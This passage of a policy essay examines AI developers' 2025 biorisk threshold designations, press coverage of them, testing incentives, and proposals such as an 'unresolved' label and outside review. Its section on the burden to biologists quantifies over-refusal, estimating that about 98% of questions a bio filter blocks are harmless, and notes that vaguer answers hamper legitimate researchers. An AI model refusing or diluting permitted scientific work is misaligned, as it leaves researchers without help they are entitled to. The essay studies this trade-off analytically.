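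The precautionary rule puts safeguards on 32 more models, 4 of which are dangerous, so developers build eight extra sets of safeguards for each additional dangerous model they cover. If a set costs 1 unit, the extra caution is worthwhile when safeguarding a dangerous model averts more than 8 units of harm. If it averts 50 units, the figure used earlier to illustrate the insurance reasoning, the rule averts 200 units of harm at a cost of 32.

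The precautionary label still carries some information. A model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, 25% after a precautionary flag, and 75% after a confirmed one. The absence of a flag is also informative, and it is more reliable under the precautionary rule. None of the 60 models that developers leave unflagged under that rule is dangerous, compared with 4 of the 92 (about 4%) that they leave unflagged when they wait for confirmation.

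This benefit disappears if developers flag everything. With all 100 models flagged, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is back to 10%, and no model is cleared. OpenAI has moved in this direction, giving one flagship model after another the High designation in biology since August 2025. Each decision may be right if the models really are more capable, but the designation no longer helps anyone tell them apart.

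The example also favours the precautionary rule, because it assumes that developers always recognise when they should be in doubt. OpenAI released o3 without a designation, although the model scored much like ChatGPT agent on most tests. Nobody can fill in the table for real models, because neither company has established which of its 2025 models were over the threshold. The public therefore has no record of true and false alarms to show how far the label can be trusted.

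### How the press read the 2025 announcements

News coverage suggests that people at first took the designations too seriously, though it is only indirect evidence of what the public believed.

Perrigo's TIME article on Claude Opus 4 opens by reporting that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. Several paragraphs later, Kaplan qualifies this by saying that Anthropic is "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan was partly responsible for the alarming opening, since he had also said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

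A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the release of Claude Opus 4 a "warning bell". It described the model as the first to "demonstrate" a certain level of bioweapons capability, but its next sentence reported that Anthropic could not rule the capability out, which is a weaker claim. The commentary still used the designation sensibly, as an early sign that less careful developers, including some that let anyone download their models, might soon have similar capabilities. Such a warning need not be certain, because other developers and governments need time to prepare.

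NBC DFW, a Texas television station, also reported Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the tighter ASL-3 controls. Readers could see that the company distinguished between two models released on the same day.

With ChatGPT agent, the qualification faded as the story spread:

- OpenAI wrote that it did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.
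- Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* opened by reporting that OpenAI said the product "might" give such help, and quoted the full sentence further down.
- Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), which drew on Transformer's article, kept the words "could potentially" but left out the lack of definitive evidence.
- IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* reported that the company had "officially classified" the agent as a high bio-risk tool.

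The headline of Nolan's article states that the agent "has the ability" to aid bioweapon development, and the text explains that a High classification means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. But Nolan also quotes two OpenAI employees who say they cannot be sure of that.

OpenAI's terminology makes this mistake more likely. "High capability" describes what a model can do, so "treated as High capability" easily becomes "High" in a headline. Anthropic's "ASL-3" refers to a set of protections and doesn't directly describe the model. Teran, writing for a specialist audience at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, did understand OpenAI's designation correctly and explained that the company believed there was a risk the agent could help novices and was taking a precautionary approach.

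This is a different problem from the one the dilution argument predicts, but it could lead to that one. Readers who believed in 2025 that OpenAI had found its product could help make a weapon may feel misled if they later learn that the company had made no such finding. A year of coverage is too little to show whether people have begun to ignore the label.

By October 2026, one prominent complaint was that the warnings had no consequences. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) discusses Bill Gates's claim that AI had crossed thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi agrees that a line was crossed, "but nothing followed", because nobody had decided in advance what should happen when it was. This criticism is unfair to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had linked their thresholds to safeguards, but it better describes governments, which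 had no agreed response to a company's announcement.

### Whether developers stop testing once the safeguards are on

A company that has already applied its safeguards has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Confirming the capability would bring bad publicity without changing the product, and showing that the model is below the threshold would bring little benefit if the next model needs the same filters.

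Ho and Berg describe a related incentive for companies to test too little or underreport their findings before a designation, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Anthropic's 2025 rule counters this, since a company that tests badly remains unsure whether its model is over the threshold and has to apply the safeguards. But once the safeguards are running, the company has no further incentive to test under the rule. Where designations are voluntary, as at OpenAI, a company could still benefit from weak testing at the start.

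Commercial pressure works in the other direction. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo while Anthropic was finishing the ASL-3 protections. If the filters drive customers away, a company has a financial reason to show that a model doesn't need them. The company also has to keep testing for the next threshold up, which would cost much more to cross. But those tests mostly concern what the model can do for experts, so they may not show how much it helps a beginner.

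The missing findings on the 2025 models fit the worry about weak incentives, but the slowness of laboratory trials could also explain them.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 forum post, argues that developers will lean towards finding a threshold "not crossed" even when they act in good faith. To find that a model is over a threshold for making weapons, a developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process, which nobody can ethically test in full, whereas one missing or uncertain step is enough to find that the model is below it. The post gives the example of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic found to be below its threshold for novel weapons but protected against that danger anyway.

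The argument is convincing for a developer that must prove that a model has crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, an uncertain step would instead have been a reason not to clear the model, so the direction of the bias depends on who carries the burden of proof.

### The burden on legitimate biologists

Safeguards also affect people with no intention of building a weapon. Bengio and colleagues point out that some of the abilities that could help an attacker are also useful in medical research, so it is hard to restrict attackers without hampering researchers. In the 100-model example, a precautionary rule puts filters on 30 harmless models instead of 2. Those filters inconvenience biologists who use the models without making the public safer.

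Even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless questions, because attackers are rare. Suppose users ask a model a million biology questions, of which 100 come from attackers. The filter catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 questions. Roughly 98% of the questions it blocks are harmless. The proportion is the same for a model that is actually over the threshold, but in that case blocking the attackers' 90 questions may justify refusing the other 5,000.

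Both companies tried to limit the burden in 2025. Anthropic later described its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was trying to block only "the most pernicious" weapons, such as those that might cause a pandemic, rather than every weapon that could kill people. This narrow focus is good for biologists, but it also means that Anthropic deliberately left some dangerous uses outside its strongest filter.

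According to Teran, OpenAI's system usually answers basic scientific questions but gives only general answers on dual-use topics. A vaccine researcher without special access who needs the details of a procedure may therefore get an answer too general to be much use.

How much a filter hinders biologists depends more on its design than on whether the company has confirmed the danger. Anthropic, for example, eased the burden on users of Claude Fable 5 by narrowing the filter without changing its standard. The best way to address concerns about refusals is therefore to test for them. SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether models refuse disguised dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that matter for research. If companies published both results, outsiders could see how much each filter hinders legitimate users and what it prevents.

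Refusals can also make it harder to tell whether a model is over the threshold. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on its biology index than older ones from the same family, because the newer models refuse risky tasks.

### A separate label for unresolved cases

Developers could publish "unresolved" as a status alongside "ruled out" and "confirmed", and give unresolved models the same safeguards as those confirmed to be over the threshold. This suggestion is an inference from the 2025 announcements, not a particular analyst's proposal.

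In the 100-model example, suppose developers label 8 models "confirmed" and the 32 they are unsure about "unresolved." The "confirmed" label is still right 75% of the time, and all 10 dangerous models are protected. Of the 32 unresolved models, 4 (12.5%) are dangerous, barely above the 10% rate for untested models, so the public would have little reason for alarm at an "unresolved" label. Most of the conflict between warning and protection comes from using one label for both groups.

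Google DeepMind already has something similar. Bengio and colleagues report that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an "early warning alert" for chemical and biological risk in 2025, which led the company to add safeguards. The phrase makes it clear that the company had not yet reached a finding. Journalists might still drop the distinction, as some did with OpenAI's wording, but "unresolved" would be harder to turn into a headline about what a model can do.

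*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* goes further and proposes several warning levels below the main threshold. Each would have a measurable trigger, such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial or how often a human has to correct the model. Companies would choose the triggers before seeing the results, so they would have less room to explain away an awkward score. The post does not specify the levels because its author did not feel expert enough, and specifying them is the difficult part. Anthropic set numerical limits for its 2025 planning trial in advance, but the upper one was probably impossible to reach.

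A developer could also leave a model in the unresolved category indefinitely, so the status would need a deadline. Ho and Berg suggest running in-depth studies at regular intervals, for example every six months, rather than for every model. They proposed this to get better evidence, and using the interval as a deadline is a further inference. The deadline should not force a yes-or-no answer. If the protections lapsed at the deadline, a company could remove them by doing nothing, and if the model automatically became "confirmed", the label would often be false. It would be more useful to require the company to publish what it has tested since the last update, what it learned and what evidence would settle the question. Anthropic already promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which would be a suitable place to publish this.

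### Stated probabilities and outside review

Labels don't show how strong a developer's doubts are. It could instead publish its estimate of the chance that a model is over the threshold, and how high that chance would have to be before the developer added safeguards.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make a similar recommendation. They assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and argue that each framework should state the greatest risk the company will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. All 12 scored below 25% on this part of the assessment. Without a stated limit, they argue, a company defines acceptable risk through whatever safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily see when it lowers its standards. Applying this idea to the status of a single model extends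 their proposal.

According to a brief on biological thresholds by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, quantitative risk thresholds measure risk directly, but their main drawback is that they are hard to implement reliably because future risks are so complex and uncertain. A figure such as 15% could also make a guess look like a measurement. Nobody learns afterwards which models were over the threshold, so outsiders could not check whether 15% of the models that a company gave a 15% chance were in fact over it.

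Stating probabilities would still expose inconsistencies. OpenAI would have had to give one figure for o3 in April 2025 and another for ChatGPT agent in July. It would then have needed to explain why the second model was so much more worrying if the figures were far apart, or why only one model had the safeguards if they were close. A wide range, such as 5% to 30%, would be enough for this comparison and more honest than a single number.

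Several analysts want outsiders to check such judgments. Ho and Berg suggest relying more on third-party tests because the companies have a stake in the results. Stelling and colleagues found that 7 of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving even an internal auditor. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, noted that Anthropic's February 2026 policy required independent review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by committing to work with them.

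SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or uses. It also proposes protecting developers from some legal liability if they submit their models to testing and address the risks that testers find. SecureBio does such testing itself and would benefit from the extra demand. But the proposal addresses a real gap, since developers often decide what outsiders may test and don't have to act on the results.

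Outside reviewers could check whether a company's doubt is genuine, but many cases would remain unresolved because the reviewers would have no better biology test than the companies do. A reviewer with access to several companies' models could also run the same tests on all of them to see whether one company is calling a model doubtful while another clears a model with the same scores.

### Different triggers for safeguards and for public warnings

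Companies and governments could also stop using the same trigger for safeguards and official warnings. They would start safeguards at a low level of suspicion but require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. This too is an inference, but Panjabi describes a public health case that worked in much the same way.

In 2023 the H5N1 influenza virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the US president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because the team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. Meanwhile, the two infections prompted the team to work with health officials to compare data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, and they found no unusual rise in cases.

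Panjabi proposes observable triggers for AI, each paired with an action. If evidence shows that someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment, Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before release. If someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier, Panjabi calls for tools to trace such designs. Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work would, in Panjabi's view, justify wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

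These would make poor triggers for a company's filters, because by the time somebody orders a dangerous sequence, the model has already helped them. They suit public warnings better, since each concerns an event outside a written test and gives officials something specific to do.

Separate triggers would leave some dangerous models without a public warning. In the 100-model example, officials would issue warnings about only 8 models, and the other 4 dangerous ones would have only safeguards. If those safeguards failed or a thief stole the weights, people outside the company would be less prepared. Publishing the models' unresolved status would reduce this problem, since specialists could follow those models without a general alert.

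A warning also has to be credible. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even while still releasing models. They doubt a report would have the same effect as a pause, which would be more convincing because the company would be giving something up. A precautionary designation is somewhere between the two, since the company pays for safeguards but keeps selling the model.

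Governments have not agreed on their own role when a model is treated as over a threshold. SecureBio says that after the public release of Claude Fable, officials worried that users could bypass its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio expects a biological case to be harder, because the danger will probably increase gradually rather than cross one clear line. It leaves open who should have the power to declare a model too dangerous.
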